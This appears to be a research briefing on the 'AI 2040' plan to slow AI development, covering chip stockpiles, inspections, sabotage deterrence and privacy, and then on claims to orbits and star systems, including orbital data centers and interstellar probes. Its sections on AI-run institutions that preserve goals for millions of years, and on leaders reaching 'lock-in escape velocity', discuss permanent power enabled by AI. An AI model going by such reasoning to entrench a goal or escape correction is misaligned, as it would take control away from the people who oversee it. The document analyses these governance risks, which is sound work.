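The plan accepts the leaks because its regulators would also slow the discovery of new algorithms, so AI would improve mainly through more compute, which is much harder to copy than algorithms. But *Additional research for Plan A* includes the objection that nothing would prevent a hidden project from developing forbidden algorithms itself.

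The Oxford report assumes that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train a model across many scattered sites. Its proposals are supposed to work even then, but inspectors would have to visit small data centers as well as large ones. Even that might eventually not be enough, because Alexander expects that no agreement between countries that distrust each other would hold if a university's computers could train a dangerous system. Inspections would therefore preserve the option to slow down only for a limited time.

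A staff member at Lightcone, an organization that helped produce the scenario, prefers to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. In many cases this might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave fewer chips for anyone to use if the agreement failed.

### The stock of chips left behind

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is mainly about the compute that would build up under the plan, which limits dangerous research but lets companies keep adding chips. Davidson compares the growing supply of chips to dry wood piled up while a fire is held back. If the limits disappeared, a later AI system would inherit all of that compute.

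In the story, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so each 100-fold increase would make it about 25 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with the compute available in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

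These figures extend a rough rule far beyond anything observed, and some steps, such as physical experiments, might not speed up as much. But even a much smaller acceleration could leave governments too little time to react. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate by another of the plan's writers that a slowdown agreement has a roughly 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years, so the risk from the chip stock is not remote.

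Davidson leans toward starting the other way around, with governments stopping the construction of new chip factories and AI data centers and letting software improve slowly. He argues that this preserves option value, because governments could allow more construction if slow software progress turned out to be unsafe. If they built the chips first and then found they couldn't control them, they would have to destroy valuable property, and the owners would resist.

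Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. More chips could also make safer methods practical. If a model that reasons in readable language needs ten times as much compute as one whose reasoning nobody can follow, a developer with ten times as many chips could use the readable model without losing any output.

Both routes leave something that is hard to remove. With Davidson's route, it is easier to tell when the limit has been broken, because people can see and count chips. Kokotajlo's would be safer if governments really could destroy the new chips when an agreement failed.

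### Would either side destroy them?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They argued that this threat already existed. Critics replied that a government may not know how far a rival's project has progressed, so it could attack because of a false alarm or wait until it was too late.

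*AI 2040* would reduce this problem by letting rivals inspect each other's data centers. But inspectors could see a project and still not know how dangerous it is. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, while experts looking at a new training method may disagree about whether it is a threat.

Davidson is more worried that a government would recognize the danger and still do nothing. Nuclear deterrence works because each country fears retaliation if it attacks. In this plan, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a violation, because its rival would destroy its data centers in return. Stopping the rival from rebuilding would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

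China would have another reason to hesitate. In the story's 2040, it has 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 percent. If both lost everything outside cold storage, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

Kokotajlo accepts that destroying data centers would cause huge losses, and thinks it should, so that nobody does it over a tariff. A government that didn't use its power to destroy them would presumably think the danger was modest. He concedes that the government's experts might be wrong, and thinks the plan is most likely to fail because of mistakes by regulators.

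The plan also has no formal procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a method that lets AI learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents argue until both countries agree to a ban. A question in the critique is why either government would give a rival power over its economy without knowing how it could settle such a dispute. One of the plan's writers replies that even this would be better than the present situation and invites proposals for a better procedure.

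The host countries might refuse as well. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they have their own interests. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that some would welcome the money and influence. That influence could complicate the plan, because a host government would be able to seize or destroy the data centers.

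### What else the equipment could do

A network tap that checks for secret training could also let a government read what people ask their AI systems. According to the critique, the plan guarantees that operators will keep no record of customers' conversations, but only on computing capacity equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Capacity equivalent to another 100 million H100s would have a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. If most work and politics involve AI by then, very little would be private.

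The writer who replied says the plan would still work with much more private computing. The written plan could easily be changed to allow this, but once the taps are installed, a later government could drop the privacy rules without building anything new. The isolated computers described in the system overview would offer stronger protection, as long as no single government could change what they report. Baker and colleagues also recommend limiting inspections to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve the use of any inspection device that can shut chips down.

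### The odds, and a letter from AI company employees

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopted the plan, and compares this to Russian roulette. His more hopeful co-author gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50 percent if a slowdown only caps compute, and 20 percent if there is no slowdown. These are judgments by people who designed the plan, and there is no record of similar agreements to test them against.

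On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could support that work without agreeing to a slowdown, data centers in Mongolia or any other part of *AI 2040*.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before negotiating with China. It could begin by requiring them to use about 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training, a split he thinks would be fairly easy to check. He also says the plan would go much more smoothly if governments started in 2027 instead of 2029, because the data centers that open in 2029 would already follow the new rules.

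## Claims on orbits and star systems

In a crisis, soldiers would have much more trouble seizing a data center in orbit than one on the ground. In November 2026, American regulators allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data center satellites into Earth orbit, which may leave less room for later arrivals. In the far future, the first AI systems to reach other stars might be able to control those star systems indefinitely.

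People are developing orbital data centers for AI, and the evidence about them comes from license conditions and company filings. The argument about star systems concerns construction by AI, and it combines well-established physics with technology that nobody has built.

### A million data centers in orbit

In January 2026, SpaceX applied for approval of orbital data centers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio equipment on American satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) repeats the company's description of the project as a "first step" toward a civilization that can use all its star's power. Solar panels would power the chips, and lasers would carry data between satellites. The panels get almost constant sunlight in an orbit that follows the line between day and night. An orbital data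 center also needs no land or grid connection.

The full Starmind constellation would have 100 gigawatts of power if each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts (an assumed figure). That is about 20 times as much as all Northern Virginia's data centers. Starmind is still far from that size. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the deadlines: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If SpaceX did only the minimum until 2038, it would then have to launch about 685 satellites a day for two years, or roughly as many every two weeks as it had launched for its Starlink internet service by March 2026.

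Nine companies plan orbital data centers, five of them American, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), but the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application. The data center contractor Introl reports that one rival, Starcloud, launched an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and used it to train a small AI model a month later. Another rival, Google, plans a test mission with its own chips in 2027.

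A rival with a valid claim to an orbit may still depend on SpaceX to get there. SpaceX launches more satellites than anyone else, and Amazon has paid it to launch some of the satellites for a competing internet service. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) cites a newspaper's estimate that Musk already controls two-thirds of all active satellites.

### Who gets a frequency

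Radio frequencies are scarce because two satellites that use the same one can interfere with each other. Governments file their companies' plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In many frequency bands, whoever files later has to coordinate with those who filed earlier. Filing costs little compared with building the satellites, and in 2021 Rwanda filed for a constellation of about 327,000.

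To discourage empty claims, the ITU cancels a filing if nobody uses the frequencies within seven years. A large constellation must then reach 10 percent of its planned size within nine years, half within twelve and all of it within fourteen, or the ITU reduces the claim. The FCC has given Starmind deadlines at the same intervals.

The FCC has its own rules against hoarding. It normally considers competing applications together, in a "processing round", so that the first applicant can't shut out the rest. As SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* explains, a company usually has to launch half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine, and post a bond of up to $5 million. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive the deadlines altogether, but the FCC extended them instead.

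Amazon's experience shows that an early claim can weaken. In 2020 the FCC approved Amazon's internet constellation on condition that it had 1,616 satellites in orbit by July 2026. In June it had only 331, according to TechSpot's *Amazon just got a reprieve* (2026). The FCC gave Amazon more time but suspended its frequency priority until March 2028, as Stan (2026) reports in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*.

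Companies that do build can keep their frequencies for decades. In 1995, Iridium and Globalstar were among the first companies to get licenses for satellite phone service, according to a 2026 FCC decision. They still share a band. In 2024, the FCC turned away SpaceX's application to use it too because the band wasn't open to newcomers.

Starmind has almost no claim of this kind. It may use radio only as a backup, has no protection from other companies' interference, and must stop transmitting if it causes any. SpaceX argues in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that such a system can't keep competitors out. That is true of radio frequencies, but a million satellites also take up room in orbit.

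### Who gets the room

No international body assigns low orbits. A company usually chooses one, gets a radio license from its government and tries to avoid whatever is already there. The first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*).

SpaceX says it has never claimed exclusive use of any orbit and that Starmind would fill only 0.005 percent of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. That figure counts a tube one kilometer wide around each satellite's path, but it is a poor measure of crowding because satellites move fast and their paths cross. In the sample layout SpaceX gave the FCC, some of the sunniest orbits hold 11,131 satellites in a single ring. The ring is about 44,600 kilometers long, so the satellites would be 4 kilometers apart, and one would pass any given point every half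 second.

A competitor could use a different altitude, and SpaceX has kept its satellites within narrow bands partly to allow this. But each new constellation leaves fewer good gaps, and latecomers have to design around all the earlier ones. Amazon arrived early and understood this, so it asked the FCC to keep SpaceX's second-generation Starlink satellites at or below 580 kilometers, away from its own. Now Amazon's sister company, Blue Origin, wants Starmind's license to state that SpaceX has no right to particular orbits.

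The satellites themselves won't occupy their orbits for long. If each lasts five years, SpaceX will have to launch 200,000 a year to maintain a constellation of a million. If it stopped launching replacements, most of the orbital space would become available again, provided the old satellites came down.

Dead satellites can obstruct an orbit long after they fail. SpaceX told the FCC that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites was inactive in orbit, but Starlink satellites fly low enough for the upper air to bring down a dead one within several years. In Starmind's sample layout, about half the satellites, or roughly 500,000, would orbit near 1,000 kilometers, where a dead one can stay up for centuries. If one in a thousand of those failed, about 500 would remain as obstacles. The FCC has postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in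 the atmosphere.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, bars any country from making part of space its national territory, whether by declaration, use or occupation. In 1976 eight countries on the equator tried to claim the parts of geostationary orbit above them, where satellites appear to stand still, but other countries refused to recognize the claim.

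But under the treaty, launching a satellite doesn't change who owns it, and the country that registered it keeps legal control. A later operator therefore can't remove someone else's dead satellite without permission, even if it blocks a useful orbit that nobody is allowed to own.

The treaty is less clear about materials. The United States decided in 2015 that its companies could own what they mined in space, and Luxembourg followed in 2017. The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement from 2020, support this view and allow "safety zones" around equipment, where visitors should first coordinate with the operator. These zones are supposed to be temporary and aren't territory, but a zone around the only good ice deposit in a crater might keep others out much as ownership would.

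Nothing in the Outer Space Treaty limits it to the solar system, so a country that claimed another star's planets would seem to violate it. But a country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, and no court could force it to give up a planet.

### Why the first allocation of stars might last

In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill argues that space settlement could fix the distribution of power for an extremely long time. He thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement of AI by AI. If star systems are much easier to defend than to seize, whoever gets them first can keep them. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

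If orbits and star systems are first allocated to whichever groups reach them, the most powerful groups at that moment get nearly everything. An auction would favor the richest. A government could also choose a fairer procedure, but a mistake in it might last as long as the claims.

MacAskill bases his estimate of the resources needed for settlement on *Eternity in Six Hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). In that paper, machines take apart Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors, which power the launch of small probes that can copy themselves on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the probes could reach more than 100 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and about 4 billion at 99 percent of it. MacAskill concludes that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it.

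A rough calculation for the Milky Way alone gives a similar answer. The energy needed to accelerate a probe of mass m to speed v is

(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) × mc²,

where c is the speed of light. For a one-ton probe at 80 percent of light speed, this is about 6 × 10¹⁹ joules, roughly what the world uses in five weeks. A hundred billion probes, about one for each star in the galaxy, would need 6 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so it would supply this in about 4.4 hours. A launcher that wasted nine-tenths of the energy would need less than two days.

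Only a civilization that already controls much of the Sun's output could easily spare this much energy. At today's rate of use, the world would take 10 billion years to use it. To capture even 1 percent of the Sun's output, energy use would have to double about 37 times, and after 13 doublings it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At one doubling a year, the fastest growth that Binder's model suggests, the 37 doublings would take less than four decades, but most of the growth would have to happen in space, which his model doesn't cover.

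A single probe would take five weeks of the world's energy, which a much richer economy could spare long before anyone surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. The main uncertainty is whether anyone can build a one-ton machine that survives the trip, slows down and then builds an industrial economy out of rock. Claims on the nearest stars might therefore begin decades before a general allocation, while the law was still unsettled.

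### When a later probe arrives first

The first probe to leave may not be the first to arrive. Suppose one leaves at speed v₁ and a rival launches a faster one, at speed v₂, after a delay of D years. With speeds as fractions of the speed of light and distances in light-years, the second probe wins at any star farther away than

D ÷ (1/v₁ − 1/v₂).

The table assumes a ten-year delay.

| Speed of the first probe | Speed of the later probe | The later probe wins beyond |
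|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 90% | 11 light-years |
| 90% | 99% | 99 light-years |
| 99% | 99.9% | about 1,100 light-years |

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so even in the last row the later probe would reach most of the galaxy first. An early launch at moderate speed secures only nearby stars. To keep a ten-year lead at a star 75,000 light-years away, the first probe would have to travel at about 99.987 percent of light speed. That takes roughly 90 times as much energy as 80 percent does, and makes slowing down much harder.

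This weakens the idea that the first to launch takes everything, but it weakens MacAskill's conclusion less. Nothing can travel faster than light, so this kind of overtaking eventually ends. Whoever first launched probes at close to that limit would reach distant stars first and might then keep them.

### Is a star system easy to defend?

The defender has the advantage of a whole star's energy and several planets' worth of material, while an attacker has to bring everything across light-years of space. If local industry doubled every year, a ten-year head start would multiply it by about 1,000 before a rival arrived with one ton of machinery.

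But an attacker that only wanted to destroy things would also have advantages. A one-ton object at 80 percent of light speed would hit with almost 300 times the energy of the largest nuclear test. The defender would get little warning, because the object would arrive not far behind the light from its launch. If it were launched from ten light-years away, the defender would have 2.5 years' warning at 80 percent of light speed and 37 days at 99 percent.

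A defender could spread its industry across thousands of small sites, so destroying it all might still be difficult. An attacker that wanted to use the star system would also have to land and rebuild afterwards, so seizing the system may be much harder than wrecking it. In that case, a group might keep its claim mostly by deterring attacks with the threat of retaliation, as countries with nuclear weapons do, and peace would depend on decisions as well as technology.

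MacAskill acknowledges that defenders' past advantages have been temporary. Castles protected their owners until attackers had good cannons. His argument works only if the defender's advantage lasts until no important weapons are left to invent. Nobody can test that now, which makes the premise about defense his weakest.

### Trade and law across light-years

Trade can change who owns a star system without changing who is rich. Suppose one group starts with 90 systems and another with 10, all equally valuable. If they trade systems at fair prices, each may end up with systems it prefers, but the first group still has about nine-tenths of the wealth. The second could catch up only by producing something the first wanted badly, or by receiving gifts.

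Law could redistribute more, but it would be slow. A court order to a system 1,000 light-years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and the court waits another 1,000 to learn whether anyone obeyed. Unless the owner wants to comply, someone also has to be close enough to enforce it. An effective law would probably have to be part of the goals of the AI systems on the first probes.

In MacAskill's version, the probes' machines would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home. People could then wait until long after launch to decide who owns what, as long as the machines kept accepting instructions and nobody else took over the transmitter.

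### Institutions that keep a goal

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions run by AI could probably keep following their original instructions for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change partly because new people replace the old ones and want different things. An AI system can make exact copies of itself, so its successors need not differ from it.

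The first requirement is to store the goal without errors. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of each piece of data and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that at least three of the five go wrong in the same interval is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Keeping the copies on several planets would also protect the data from a local disaster.

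Even with perfect storage, an AI system that keeps learning may come to interpret its goal differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, for important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgment. To reduce the effect of how the facts are presented, the institution could brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer. Other AI systems could supervise those that need long experience to do their jobs.

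These methods work well against random errors. If one copy in ten misjudges a case by chance, a vote among a hundred copies will almost never go wrong. But if the original system has a flaw, every copy has it too, and they will all vote for the same wrong answer. Preserving a goal faithfully is therefore valuable only if developers got it right the first time, which they can't yet do reliably.

An institution could also avoid ideas that might change its mind. In the extreme case, it might stop all philosophy or even all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution that stopped technological progress too early might never leave the Earth and would die with it. They also consider the possibility that institutions that keep thinking about ethics all reach similar conclusions, which would make their starting goals matter much less.

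Outsiders could still end such an institution. The paper's strongest claims assume that the institution begins with unchallenged military and economic power, or that most of the world's powers agree to create it. It could then watch for rivals and stop them from settling space independently. Even so, it might meet a more powerful alien civilization, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible and say little about whether anyone would choose it.

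### From ten years in power to ten million

A group can start towards permanent rule before it has the technology to make its rule permanent. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can guarantee themselves only ten years in power. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, by analogy with the speed a rocket needs to leave a planet for good. The decisive moment might come in the first decade, while the leaders' power still looks temporary.

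How long the leaders keep power depends on their chance of failure at each step. If it is always 10 percent, they have about a 35 percent chance of lasting through ten steps, or roughly 10,000 years, and a 12 percent chance of lasting through twenty, or about 10 million years. Eventually they will almost certainly fail. But if the chance of failure halves at each step, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

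The leaders therefore have to strengthen their hold on power faster than new threats appear. Past rulers have rarely managed this for long, because they aged, quarreled with their heirs and faced foreign enemies. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles. Opponents have their best chance during the first few steps, when the leaders are most at risk.

He thinks good values might persist in the same way. The founders of the United States wrote liberal principles into a constitution that has lasted, with many changes, for more than two centuries. If the United States led the development of advanced AI and built those principles into AI-run institutions, the principles could last far longer.

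### What would still be there

The first machines at another star would probably be obsolete within a few decades, because their successors would rebuild everything. Ownership could last longer, but only while some institution recognized and defended it. MacAskill is mainly concerned with values, which could survive even if all the equipment, and even the rulers, were replaced. If he is right, early infrastructure would matter because it gave a group with particular values the power to settle first.

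Starmind will have very little influence on who owns the galaxy, because its million satellites last five years each and its license lasts 15. Cheap rockets and experience running machines in space could help SpaceX, or whoever controls it, expand farther into space. But a rival has decades to catch up, and governments still license launches and radio use.

Launching probes to other stars would be much harder to undo. A radio message sent one year after a probe leaves at 99 percent of light speed would take 99 years to catch it. Finnveden and colleagues give a related example of lock-in, in which independent groups send settlers in different directions and nobody may ever be able to coordinate them all again.

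Humanity as a whole would lose very little by waiting to decide, because the expansion of the universe puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, as Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). But a competitor that waited while the others launched could lose almost everything. An agreement not to launch would be easiest to enforce while only a few companies and countries could build the probes and every launcher was still within reach of the Earth.
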